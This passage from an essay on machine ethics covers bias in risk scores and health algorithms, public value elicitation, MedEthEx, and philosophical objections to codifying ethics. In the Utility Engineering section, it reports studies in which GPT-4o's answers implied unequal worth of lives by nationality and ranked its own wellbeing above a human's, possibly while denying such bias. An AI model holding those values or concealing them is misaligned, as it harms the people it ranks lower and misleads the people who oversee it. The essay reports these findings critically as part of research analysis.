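A distraction might also affect a model's verdict even when the model lists the right facts. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short emotional stories, such as one about a foul smell, before moral questions. In cases with a clearly better option, the unpleasant stories made one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, over 30% less likely on average to follow the relevant moral rule. The effects on GPT-4.1, the largest model tested, were much weaker.

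Results also depend on how researchers ask the question. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, asked models to write a checklist of what a good analysis of each dilemma should cover. Checklists from three leading models included 84% to 89% of the points on checklists by philosophers, while the same models' ordinary answers covered only 68% to 72%. The models may therefore be able to identify considerations that they leave out when giving advice. However, Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, scored 86% on the checklist test, higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test may therefore mainly reward long lists of standard considerations, which would not necessarily help a model spot the daughter in the nurse's notes.

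### Do people do any better with the same facts?

Defenders of moral calculation can reply that people rely on the same poor data and add noise of their own. A judge who reads a list of arrests doesn't know about the undetected crimes either.

This is a good reply when the judge knows nothing extra, but removing noise may not help much. Suppose bad records give both a judge and a formula a bias of 5, and the judge also has a noise of 3. The judge's mean squared error is 25 + 9 = 34 and the formula's is 25, so using the formula still leaves about three-quarters of the judge's error. The reply also fails against judges like the successful ones in Angelova's study, who had useful facts that the algorithm lacked. A judge who knows that police in one district arrest people for trivial offences can also give those arrests less weight, while a formula counts them in full until somebody changes it.

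### Testing how much depends on each input

A formal system makes it easy to change an estimate and see whether the verdict changes, which is known as *sensitivity testing*. A useful test has to change related estimates together, because errors in them often occur together. Someone who misjudges one stranger, for example, will probably misjudge the other for the same reason. In the example of the friend and the strangers, B still wins if the user is wrong about any one person's pleasure by one or two steps on the five-step scale. But the mistake that opened this section, an error of two steps about both strangers, reversed the result.

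The COMPAS tool had seemed well calibrated for both races, since at each score about the same share of black and white defendants were rearrested. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) asked how many white reoffenders police would need to have missed for this finding to fail, assuming for simplicity that the records on black defendants were complete. The answer was only 20 if all of them had a score of 8, or 30 if their scores were more spread out.

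They also recalculated the AUC, which measures how well a score ranks people by risk. For white defendants it was about 0.69. If another 5% of them had reoffended undetected, the true figure could be from 0.63 to 0.76. If another 12% had, it could be from 0.51 (barely better than tossing a coin) to 0.84.

These ranges are wide because the researchers assumed very little about who escapes arrest. They show how much the evidence for COMPAS depends on the quality of the records. Few people could say how much their own judgement depends on the quality of their information. But a sensitivity test can't show which figure is right or reveal a missing input, such as a third stranger the user forgot to list.

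### Asking for more, or declining to answer

If the user is unsure whether B will please or displease the strangers, B's total could be anywhere from −0.8 to 2.4. A's total of 0.6 lies within that range, so either option could score higher. A well-designed program would then prompt the user for more information about the strangers instead of choosing.

MedEthEx, the Andersons' medical adviser, has a limited safeguard against missing facts. It advises health workers on whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to persuade them. The program prompts the user for details of the case and can request more information. It recommends an option only if its principle ranks that option above the other. Anderson and colleagues also suggest that an adviser could pass a decision back to the user where experts disagree, though this addresses disputed values, not missing facts.

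Language models can request a wider range of information. In the first IASEAI experiment, raters preferred four of the six models to the public at identifying what other information would help. On the new scenarios, Gemini 1.5 Flash kept this advantage even though it was worse at identifying the relevant facts it had been given. But the researchers had instructed the models to look for missing information, so the results don't show that a model would request it when a user simply wanted an answer.

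Declining to answer also has drawbacks. A defendant waiting for a bail decision stays in a cell until somebody makes one, and the person who takes over the case may have no more information than the program had. Declining is most useful when that person can find out more, for instance by phoning the defendant's employer.

Both remedies work only if the system can detect that a fact is missing. The designers of MedEthEx knew that pressure from other people can make a refusal less than fully autonomous, so a program like theirs could ask its user whether the patient's daughter had influenced him. If they had not thought of this, the program would not have asked or declined to give a recommendation. It would have recommended accepting his refusal.

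## Who decides what the calculation should count as good?

Even with every relevant fact about a patient, MedEthEx could not advise anyone until somebody had decided how much the patient's freedom to refuse treatment matters compared with his health. *Value specification* means deciding what a system should count as good or bad, and how much weight to give it. This leads to the objection that a machine doing moral calculation can be impartial only relative to weights that somebody chose.

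Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients, one who would gain 30 years of life from it and one who would gain 10. A program that counts every person equally would give neither patient priority, so it might draw lots. A program that counts every year of life equally would always choose the patient who would gain 30 years. Each program is impartial about what it counts, so more accurate calculation would not settle which one the hospital should buy.

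### Cost in place of need

The choice of what to count can do great harm even when it looks like a technical detail. American health systems use software to find patients who are likely to become seriously ill and need extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used program, which covered 70 million patients a year according to *dissecting algorithmic bias*, a set of slides about the study.

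The program gave each patient a score that predicted the future cost of their health care. Its designers used cost as a proxy for illness. Sicker people usually cost more to treat, but American health systems spend less on Black patients than on White patients with the same needs, partly because Black patients have less access to care. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

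Suppose two patients have the same illnesses. One sees a specialist whenever she needs to and costs $10,000 a year. The other struggles to get appointments and costs $6,000. If the hospital offers extra help to everyone with a predicted cost above $8,000, it will help only the patient who already gets more care.

According to the slides, the program predicted costs accurately, so a company that checked the program's forecasts against the bills would have found nothing wrong. But only 17.7% of the patients who qualified for extra help were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that this share would rise to 46.5% if Black and White patients with the same score were equally sick.

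The researchers then worked with the program's manufacturer to change what it predicted from cost alone to a combination of cost and health, and most of the racial gap disappeared. The main problem had been the choice of what to predict rather than the accuracy of the predictions.

Even with a perfect measure of illness, a health system with limited places for extra help would face a moral choice. The sickest patients are not always the ones who would benefit most, so the system has to decide whether to give more weight to how sick patients are or to how much they would benefit.

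### Fairness has to be specified too

Requiring the program to be fair may not avoid such problems, because there are several measures of fairness and they can conflict. The best-known dispute concerns the COMPAS risk score. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for both races, because about the same share of high-risk black and white defendants went on to reoffend.

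Both claims were correct. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains why with an equation:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times \text{TPR}$$

The terms are shares of a group of defendants:

- $p$ is the *base rate*, the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV is the *positive predictive value*, the share of those flagged as high-risk who reoffend.
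- TPR is the *true positive rate*, the share of those who reoffend whom the tool had flagged.
- FPR is the *false positive rate*, the share of those who do not reoffend whom the tool had flagged anyway.

Northpointe used the PPV, while ProPublica's main complaint was about the FPR. If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, the equation implies that their FPRs differ. The table shows this for two groups of 1,000 people, both with a PPV and TPR of 0.6.

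| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged (60%) | 300 | 120 |
| Total flagged, if 60% of them reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| People flagged who do not reoffend | 200 | 80 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 0.4 | 80/800 = 0.1 |

A person in the first group who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged as such a person in the second, although the tool is equally reliable for both groups by the other two measures.

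In the Florida data that ProPublica used, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants were recorded as reoffending. If the positive predictive value and true positive rate had been equal for both groups, these base rates would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The real gap was larger because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of black reoffenders than of white ones.

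A designer could lower the first group's false positive rate to 0.1, so that the tool wrongly flagged 50 people in that group instead of 200. But if the PPV stayed at 0.6, the tool would catch only 75 of the group's 500 reoffenders. The designer could instead raise the second group's false positive rate to 0.4, but the tool would then flag 320 people who would not reoffend. Even if it also caught all 200 reoffenders in that group, only 38% of the people it flagged would reoffend, so a high-risk rating would be a much weaker sign of reoffending than in the first group.

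Better prediction would reduce the conflict, and a tool that never made mistakes would remove it. But the scores courts use are far from perfect, so somebody has to decide which measure to compromise on. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". A defendant who would not have reoffended has good reason to care about the false positive rate. A judge needs a high-risk rating to mean the same thing for everyone, and people who live near the defendants may care most about the reoffenders whom the tool misses. The equation shows what each of them would have to give up, but not whose interests should come first.

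The right measure may also depend on what happens to the people flagged. A false positive in a bail decision can put a harmless person in jail. In the health program, a high score brought extra help, so missing someone who was ill was the more serious mistake.

### Why a risk threshold is a moral choice

As the bail example showed, the risk at which a court should jail someone depends on how bad it thinks each kind of mistake is. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as flagging someone who would not reoffend. A ratio of 2.6 puts the threshold at about 28%, and a ratio of 15 puts it at about 6%. A defendant with a 15% risk of reoffending would be released under the 28% threshold but jailed under the 6% one.

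Researchers can study the harms of crime and of jail, but they have to decide which harms to count. A study that counts a defendant's lost wages but not his children's distress will make jail look less harmful. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also ask whether violent crimes should have a lower threshold than other crimes.

### Taking the weights from the public

If programmers should not choose the weights themselves, they could ask other people. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tried this for kidney exchanges, which serve patients whose willing donors have incompatible kidneys. An algorithm finds swaps in which two patients each receive a kidney from the other's donor. Committees often set the algorithm's priorities case by case, in ways that outsiders cannot easily understand.

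The researchers worked in three steps:

1. They asked 100 people online which facts about patients a kidney policy morally ought to consider and which it ought not to. The most popular were age, behaviour that affects health, and general health.
2. They turned these into eight imaginary patients. Each was 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and was either otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. Another 289 people chose who should get a kidney in all 28 possible pairs.
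3. They gave each type of patient a score $s$, so that the chance of a participant choosing patient $i$ over patient $j$ was as close as possible to

$$\frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}$$

The table shows four of the eight patients.

| Age | Drinks | Other health | How often chosen | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | One a month | Healthy | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30 | One a month | Cancer in remission | 76.8% | 0.236 |
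| 70 | One a month | Healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 70 | Five a day | Cancer in remission | 6.4% | 0.003 |

The researchers used the scores only to break ties between sets of swaps that gave kidneys to the same number of people. In simulations, the ordinary algorithm found kidneys for about 62% of each type of patient. The new algorithm found kidneys for about as many people overall, but it matched the highest-scoring patients nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring ones. The change mainly affected pairs whose blood types made them hard to match, such as those with a type O patient, and made little difference to patients who were easy to match.

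A score of this kind measures how often people prefer one patient to another, not how much more important they think it is to save that patient. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* that if 90% of people would choose a young patient over an old one, it does not follow that society values the young patient nine times as much. Almost everyone might have only a slight preference.

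Freedman and colleagues tested whether this mattered by replacing the scores with evenly spaced ones from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order. The results hardly changed, so only the order mattered for breaking ties. But the original scores would matter a great deal if an exchange used them to decide how many people to help. Four young patients with cancer in remission have a combined score of 0.94, less than the 1.00 of one healthy young patient. The algorithm would help the healthy patient instead of the other four, although nobody in the survey had been asked to make such a choice.

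### Letting 1.3 million people vote

Noothigattu and colleagues used a much larger survey, with about 18 million answers from 1.3 million people. The answers came from the Moral Machine website, where people decide what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail and it must kill one of two groups. The researchers described each group by facts such as the number of men, women, doctors, athletes and dogs in it, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. They used each person's answers to estimate how much weight that person gave to each fact, then averaged the weights across everyone so that a car could apply the result in a split second.

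When there were two options, the average picked the same winner as a simulated vote of the individual models 98.2% of the time. Averaging is therefore a good shortcut for the vote, but this result does not show that the individual models match what people think. The researchers had to estimate 23 weights for each person from only about 14 answers. They acknowledge this problem and mention later work that reduces it by letting the models of different voters share information.

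They also expect many voters' careless mistakes to cancel out. This is plausible for random errors, but averaging does not remove a bias that most voters share. If people tend to undervalue the lives of homeless people, adding a million votes will only give a more precise measure of that tendency.

Averaging can also hide disagreement. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) describes two voters who both want fewer deaths, but one would rather sacrifice pedestrians and the other passengers. If their weights are +1 and −1, the average is zero, which is the weight of someone who doesn't care, so it represents neither voter. If 60% of voters have a weight of +1 and 40% have −1, the average is +0.2, and the car will sacrifice the pedestrians in every otherwise equal case, so the minority will lose every time instead of 60% of the time.

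### Filtering out preferences that people reject

People often have biases that they themselves disapprove of. Freedman and colleagues note that if they had included race in their descriptions of patients, their algorithm might have learned to use it. Most of their participants thought race should not count, so asking people which facts matter before asking them to choose between patients filtered it out. The Moral Machine data had no such filter, and Noothigattu and colleagues themselves ask whether gender and profession should help determine who lives.

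The kidney filter was fairly weak. Nine people said that a patient's criminal record should count and four said that it should not, so criminal record passed the filter, which required more supporters than opponents. The researchers left it out only because they used the three most popular categories. The filter also cannot remove every indirect effect. If heavy drinking is more common among men, giving heavy drinkers low priority will mean fewer kidneys for men, even if every participant thinks sex should be irrelevant.

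A stronger filter would keep only *considered preferences*, which people still hold after learning the relevant facts and seeing what their choices imply. Participants in the kidney survey generally treated heavy drinking as a stronger reason against a patient than cancer in remission. Designers could point this out, tell people how each condition affects survival, and ask whether they stand by their answers. They could also ask the same questions a week later and discard answers that changed for no reason.

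Better-informed voters may help too. For an algorithm that distributes donated food in Pittsburgh, other researchers questioned a few dozen donors, volunteers, charity workers and recipient organisations. Many answered up to 100 questions, and models built from their answers predicted about 90% of their choices.

None of this guarantees good values. Some people will reflect carefully and still endorse a prejudice. Somebody also has to choose who votes and which facts they see. A kidney patient might reasonably object to a panel of only healthy people.

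### The values of a language model when nobody specifies any

A user who asks a language model to choose a flight or cut a budget may not mention values. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) lists 30 everyday tasks of this kind. A model that picks the cheapest flight gives little or no weight to carbon emissions, whether or not anyone intended that.

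Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure such weights. They showed models pairs of descriptions of the world and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question with the descriptions in both orders, then used the answers to fit a score, or *utility*, for each outcome. The scores fitted the choices of larger models better. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes were circular, meaning that the model preferred X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

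To compare lives, they asked about different numbers of people from different countries and fitted a curve for each country:

$$U(N) = a \ln N + b$$

Here $N$ is the number of lives, and $a$ and $b$ are estimates for that country. If $a$ is 1 for two countries, but $b$ is 0 for one and −2.3 for the other, ten lives from the second country have about the same utility as one life from the first.

By this method, GPT-4o's answers implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life. They also ranked lives in Pakistan above those in China, and both above those in the United States. They put the model's own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If asked directly, the model might deny favouring any country.

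Critics have several objections to these figures:

- The models could not answer that the lives were equally valuable. When other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o consistently chose it.
- The wording matters. One critic rephrased the question and found much weaker preferences between nationalities.
- The models had to answer immediately. One of the original researchers has said that the exchange rates move much closer to equality when models can reason first.

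The researchers ask each question with the options in both orders, so a model that picks the first option when undecided ends up with a 50–50 split, which their method correctly treats as indifference. That is a reasonable reply to the worry about order, but it doesn't explain why a neutral option or a new wording changes the results so much.

The ten-to-one figure is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4o has a stable view about nationality. However, an unstable preference can still do harm. If a hospital's software requires a model to pick one of two patients, the result may depend on how a programmer phrased the question. The hospital could avoid this by allowing ties and settling them by lot.

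Later measurements are mixed. The pseudonymous blogger Arctotherium, in *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, applied a similar method to newer models and found only one, Grok 4 Fast, whose answers implied roughly equal value for people of different races and sexes. The same objections apply to these results. In *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025), language models chose between imaginary immigrants, and most nationalities had no statistically significant effect on the choice. The models chose women slightly more often, as people do. *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?* (2026) also found a small difference between male and female cues, in the same direction in all seven models tested.

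*A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) asked language models how much compensation people in different countries should get for a one-hour delay. The amounts varied between countries and between models, and some models were much more sensitive to the wording than others. The right answer is not obvious, because paying everyone the same ignores differences in wages and prices, while paying according to wages treats a poor person's hour as worth less. The study takes no position on which is fairer.

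A model's values may also come from an unexpected source. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared how people and language models from China and the United States answered moral questionnaires, and found that American values persisted even in the Chinese models. A Chinese hospital could not assume that a Chinese model's answers would reflect its patients' views.

Mazeika and colleagues propose changing a model's preferences to match those of a *citizens' assembly*, a randomly chosen group of citizens who discuss an issue before deciding. When they tried this, the model's political bias fell, including on questions outside its training. But they simulated the assembly using American census data, so no real people discussed the issues, and the model's users in other countries had no representatives.

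### Are human values any better specified?

Defenders of moral calculation can reply that people rarely specify their values either. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that strict and lenient judges differ partly in whether they would rather jail someone harmless or release someone who reoffends. Judges don't have to write down how much risk they will tolerate, so a defendant cannot easily find out that another judge would have tolerated twice as much.

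Writing a value down makes it easier to challenge. A doctor who offered less help to Black patients because they had cost less in the past might never have noticed doing so, and an outsider would have found it hard to prove. Because the health program used one fixed target and recorded its scores, Obermeyer and colleagues could compare patients with the same score, identify the cause and propose a different target. ProPublica could similarly calculate COMPAS's error rates, which gave people specific figures to argue about.

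This is a strong reply for a system with published weights. It is weaker for COMPAS, whose owner keeps the formula secret, and weaker still for a language model, whose weights on people's lives are not written down and seem to change with the question. A mistake in a widely used program also affects far more people than one doctor's prejudice. The wrong target in the health program affected decisions about millions of patients before anyone published the problem.

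People also need the power to change the weights. A patient who learns that a hospital ranks people by cost can complain, but the hospital may have bought the program from a company that will not alter it. A court or regulator that requires published weights would therefore have to say who can contest them and who must respond.

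## Can ethics be put into a formula at all?

Choosing the right weights helps only if weights can capture what makes an act right. Anderson and colleagues, who built JEREMY, decided that its formula could not. They write that most ethicists think act utilitarianism permits violating someone's rights whenever this is likely to produce the greatest net good. JEREMY would recommend killing one unimportant person to save five important ones if the user's estimates gave that option the greatest net good, and more exact arithmetic would not change this.

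The team turned to the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who argued in *The Right and the Good* (1930) that people have several basic duties, each of which holds unless a stronger one overrides it. He called these *prima facie duties* and listed seven: keeping promises, making amends for wrongs, returning favours, treating people as they deserve, doing good, avoiding harm and improving oneself. On his account, the duty to avoid harm is stronger than the duty to do good, so it is wrong to kill one person to save five.

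Ross offered only intuition for resolving conflicts between duties. Anderson and colleagues objected that people could justify whatever they felt like doing by declaring that the duty supporting it was the most important. They built MedEthEx to provide a procedure instead.

### How MedEthEx works

MedEthEx deals with a single dilemma, whether to accept a competent adult's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. The relevant duties are to avoid harm, do good and respect the patient's autonomy. A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation, is free of outside pressure, and is not acting from something like pain or an irrational fear.

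The program learns and applies a rule in four steps:

1. An ethicist describes a case and scores both actions on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to 2 for the greatest satisfaction.
2. The ethicist says which action is right.
3. The program searches for a rule that gives the right answer in every case so far.
4. When a health worker has a new case, the program asks questions about it, turns the answers into scores and applies the rule.

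The table shows the four cases from which it learned. Each pair of scores gives trying again first and accepting second.

| Refused treatment | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Autonomy | Right action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic for a deadly infection, refused on religious grounds | 2, −2 | 2, −2 | −1, 2 | Accept |
| Drug that eases some symptoms of a virus, refused because of false rumours | 0, 0 | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | Accept |
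| Chemotherapy that would add a few months, refused by a patient who has convinced himself he has no cancer | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | Try again |
| Simple surgery for a disfiguring growth, refused because of apparent depression | 0, 0 | 2, −2 | −1, 1 | Try again |

The man who refuses the antibiotic will probably die. If MedEthEx added up the scores as JEREMY does, trying again would score 3 and accepting his refusal would score −2. The ethicists would accept his refusal, because it follows from long-standing beliefs and a patient should have control over his own body.

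Changing the weights would not fix the sum. Let $h$, $b$ and $a$ be the weights for harm, benefit and autonomy. The chemotherapy case and the antibiotic case require, in that order,

$$2h + 2b > 2a \qquad \text{and} \qquad 4h + 4b < 3a$$

Doubling the first inequality gives $4h + 4b > 4a$, which contradicts the second if autonomy has any positive weight. A sum would work only if a fully autonomous refusal could score much higher than the scale allows.

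MedEthEx avoids this problem by learning conditions instead of weights. Under its rule, a health worker should try again to change a patient's mind only if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause some harm or deprive the patient of a significant benefit. The worker should therefore accept any fully autonomous refusal, whatever the other scores.

### What 18 cases can show

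Three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy make 18 possible cases. The rule learned from four of them gives an answer in all 18. People therefore do not always need a fresh intuition when duties conflict. Sometimes a few agreed cases yield a rule that anyone can read, and that a nurse could apply the same way at the start and end of a long shift.

But 18 cases are very few, and in half of them the patient's refusal is fully autonomous, which is enough to decide the case. Once someone knows the scores, the rule is simple enough to print on a card. The hard part is judging whether a refusal is fully autonomous, and MedEthEx relies on the health worker's answers for that.

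The right answers also came from people: two bioethicists, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and the team's own ethicist. Anderson and colleagues accept that the program can learn only where experts agree. It was trained on four cases, so its verdicts on the other 14 are extrapolations. None of the four involved some harm but no lost benefit, for example, yet the rule's verdict in such a case is to try again. That may be right, but the training cases don't test it. A good test would be to have other ethicists judge the remaining 14 cases without seeing the rule.

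The team also takes the rule as support for Ross's view that avoiding harm matters more than doing good. This is weak support, because the ethicists who supplied the answers may already have shared his view.

### Principles without expert intuitions

Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, argue that a machine should not learn from ethicists' intuitions at all. Irrelevant details can sway moral intuitions, and they doubt that ethicists' are any better than other people's. (They admit that the review they cite for this doubt examined how ethicists behave, not how good their intuitions are.)

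Hooker and Kim also object to scoring autonomy. Suppose a company could please 10,000 shareholders by giving false testimony that sends an innocent manager to prison. If each shareholder's gain counts as 1, the violation of the manager's autonomy must count as −10,001 to make the total negative. With one shareholder, −2 would be enough. Hooker and Kim see no reason why the manager's autonomy should matter more when more people would profit from violating it. This is a good objection to adding up scores, but a rule like MedEthEx's could avoid it by forbidding false testimony whatever the shareholders gain.

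Hooker and Kim propose a deontological alternative, built on rules. They treat every action as part of a plan: if certain reasons apply, do this. A plan must pass three tests:

- **Generalisation.** The agent must be able to believe, rationally, that the plan would still be possible if everyone with the same reasons did the same thing.
- **Autonomy.** The plan must not interfere with other people's ethical plans, unless they have given informed consent.
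- **Utility.** No other available plan that passes the first two tests should have better expected results.

They write the first test as a formula:

$$\Diamond P\big(C(a) \wedge A(a) \wedge \forall x\,(C(x) \Rightarrow A(x))\big)$$

$C(a)$ means the reasons apply to agent $a$, and $A(a)$ means the agent does the action. The part with $\forall x$ means everyone to whom the reasons apply does it too. $P$ means all this is physically possible, and $\Diamond$ means the agent can rationally believe that it is. Someone who lies whenever it is convenient fails the test, because if everyone did this, nobody would believe the lies.

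Hooker and Kim apply their principles to a case from the Andersons' related work on medication reminders, in which a patient does not want to take a medicine that would make him slightly more comfortable. The Andersons say the machine should not notify a supervisor, because that would violate the patient's autonomy. Hooker and Kim reply that notifying the supervisor would not interfere with anything the patient plans to do. He may prefer that the supervisor not know, but they do not count that preference as a plan. Their principles therefore favour notifying the supervisor, since the medicine does some good. If the patient would lose privileges as a result, the machine would first need his informed consent to the policy.

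The two systems give opposite advice about the same patient, so someone has to decide which idea of autonomy is correct. It is hard to see how to do that without intuitions. Under Hooker and Kim's definition, a clinic that tells a man's employer about his illness does not violate his autonomy unless the disclosure interferes with something he plans to do. Many people would reject the definition for that reason.

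The generalisation test also depends on how someone describes the plan. Hooker and Kim imagine an ambulance driver who uses the siren because he is late for a meeting with his boss. His plan passes if he describes it as using the siren only when heavy traffic delays him on the way to see his boss, because that rarely happens and the city would not crack down. It fails if he describes it as using the siren whenever being on time really matters. Hooker and Kim require the most general description that is true to his reasons, but concede that people must still work out that description and supply the facts.

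A guest essay on the website Reducing Suffering draws the opposite conclusion from the need for precision. It argues that machines should follow *preference utilitarianism*, which tells them to satisfy preferences, because non-utilitarian theories rely on distinctions too vague to program, such as that between causing harm and allowing it. But the essay admits that someone still has to define "preference", and Hooker and Kim similarly leave "interferes with" undefined. Being easier to program also would not make a theory true.

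### Will any list of rules run out?

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, doubts that anyone could write down an adult's moral outlook as a set of principles. He thinks a kind person sees what a situation requires rather than applying a rule about kindness. Often it requires sparing someone's feelings, but sometimes the important fact is that another person has a right, and sparing feelings would be wrong. A kind person has to tell these situations apart, so kindness requires a sense of fairness too. McDowell concludes that virtue is one complex ability to notice what matters.

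He argues that if someone tried to turn this ability into a code, cases "would inevitably turn up" in which applying the code mechanically would strike them as wrong. He credits Aristotle with the idea that the best generalisations about conduct hold only for the most part.

McDowell argues that consistent behaviour never proves that a person is following a particular rule, even one they can't state. He uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a pupil who seems to have learned to add 2 gets every number right up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004 and 1,008. The pupil's earlier answers fitted "add 2", but they also fitted whatever he was really doing. This removes one reason to believe in a hidden moral formula, though it does not prove that there isn't one.

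McDowell also denies that good judgement always consists of weighing reasons. In his view, when courage requires someone to stay, the danger is "silenced" for a truly courageous person, so it gives them no reason to run, rather than a reason that is outweighed. JEREMY cannot represent this, because it counts every pleasure and displeasure in its total. MedEthEx can at least copy the result, because harm and benefit no longer affect its answer once a refusal is fully autonomous.

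If McDowell is right, no machine with an explicit code could reach the right verdict every time. But his argument does not establish how often the code would fail, and a code that failed in one case out of 500 might still outperform most people. His argument also does not rule out that a machine that does not rely on a code could do better.

### Can a reason change sides?

Ross accepted some general principles, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, he did not think it useful to look for exceptionless principles about what to do when all the duties are considered together. MedEthEx is an attempt to find such a principle for one small area of medicine.

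The philosopher Jonathan Dancy goes further and defends *particularism*, the view that moral judgement does not depend on principles. He says that a reason in one case may be no reason in another, "or even a reason on the other side", in a passage quoted in PhilPapers' *Moral Particularism*. For example, pleasure usually counts in favour of an act, but the pleasure of a crowd at a public flogging seems to make the flogging worse. JEREMY would add the crowd's pleasure to the total, so a large enough crowd would justify the flogging.

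The MedEthEx program relies on the related assumption that if an action is right in one case, it is also right in any case where every duty favours it at least as strongly. Anderson and colleagues regard this as common sense, but Dancy would reject it as a general rule.

A program can, however, let one fact reverse the effect of another. If $p$ is the spectators' pleasure, and $s$ is 1 when it is innocent and −1 when they are enjoying someone's pain, the program can add $sp$ to the total instead of $p$. Dancy's point about reasons therefore rules out fixed weights but not formulas. To rule out formulas, he would also have to show that an unlimited number of facts can reverse or cancel a reason.

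According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, one motive for particularism is that brilliant philosophers have long searched for true moral principles without reaching wide agreement. This is weak evidence for particularism, because philosophers also disagree about particular cases, and that disagreement counts equally against judging without principles.

Particularists hold that whether an act is right depends on the features of the particular situation. If so, two situations that are alike in every respect should get the same verdict. In principle, then, there is a complete list of situations and their verdicts, although nobody could write it out. A machine might learn to approximate it from examples. Particularism is therefore a problem for machines that apply a few principles, but it does not rule out a machine that reaches right verdicts.

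### Learning from cases, and judging for reasons

A language model may seem to avoid both McDowell's and Dancy's objections. It learns largely from examples, as McDowell's kind person presumably did, and its makers do not have to state what the examples have in common. Strictly speaking, the model is still a formula, but it contains far too many numbers for anyone to read it as a moral principle.

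Like the pupil who wrote 1,004, a model that has answered familiar dilemmas well may answer a new one in an unexpected way. People may too, but they share much of their upbringing and experience with those who judge them, so they are more likely to continue as others expect.

Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, grants that a machine might one day produce exactly the rulings that a good human judge would, but he thinks it should not be a judge, because predicting a ruling is not judging. He imagines a Martian who predicts rulings word for word by tracking every particle in the universe. If one ruling orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings and Tom asks why, the Martian can only say that, given how the particles were arranged, a human judge would have printed those words. That explanation does not justify making Tom pay. Afrouzi thinks that a system that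 works by statistical correlation is equally unable to justify its rulings.

The law professor Eugene Volokh has argued that an AI judge need only give persuasive reasons for its ruling, whether or not those reasons led to it. Afrouzi replies that judges must base their decisions on reasons, not add them afterwards. He says that in many cases there may be no right outcome until the court has decided, and that the outcome is then right partly because the court reached it by a defensible process.

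Some people object that a judge's decisions also come from physical events in the brain. Afrouzi answers that brain cells correspond to a computer's circuits, not to its algorithm, and that human reasoning happens at a higher level. I find this reply incomplete, because a model's statistical processing might also support reasoning at a higher level. Afrouzi assumes it does not, and limits his argument to systems that decide by correlation.

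Researchers can partly test whether a stated reason influences a decision by changing the fact it cites. In the war crimes experiment, changing the precedent affected GPT-4o's rulings but had no detectable effect on the judges' rulings, even though the judges discussed the precedent in their reasons. Afrouzi could say that GPT-4o's response was still only a correlation, but the result makes it harder to assume that human judges decide for the reasons they give.

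Afrouzi's objection is also less troublesome for MedEthEx. If a patient's daughter asks why the doctor should accept her father's refusal, the answer under the program's rule is that the refusal is fully autonomous, and that is what determined the recommendation. Explicit rules make a program more vulnerable to McDowell's objection but less vulnerable to Afrouzi's, and the reverse is true of a language model.

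The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser use both kinds of objection against autonomous weapons. *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), a blog post about their work, explains their first objection, that such a weapon would have to replicate human moral judgement, which nobody can codify. Their second is that even a weapon that always chose the right target could not act for the right reasons. They compare it to a soldier who fights out of racial hatred, and to a sociopath who is not moved by moral reasons. Even if such soldiers killed only legitimate targets, many people would be uneasy about sending an army of them to war.

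The codification objection is that an autonomous weapon could not reliably reach the right verdicts, while the objection about reasons is only that it could not be a proper moral agent. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept that making significantly fewer mistakes than soldiers could outweigh such a weapon's lack of right reasons.

The essay on Reducing Suffering replies that a machine's potential victims care about what it does rather than its inner life, just as nobody cares about a thunderstorm's intentions. This is persuasive if the alternative is a well-meaning soldier who kills more civilians by mistake. The objection is also weaker against programs that only advise than against machines that act alone. A doctor who uses MedEthEx can accept a patient's refusal of treatment out of respect for the patient, even though the program has no such respect.

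### Rules or discretion?

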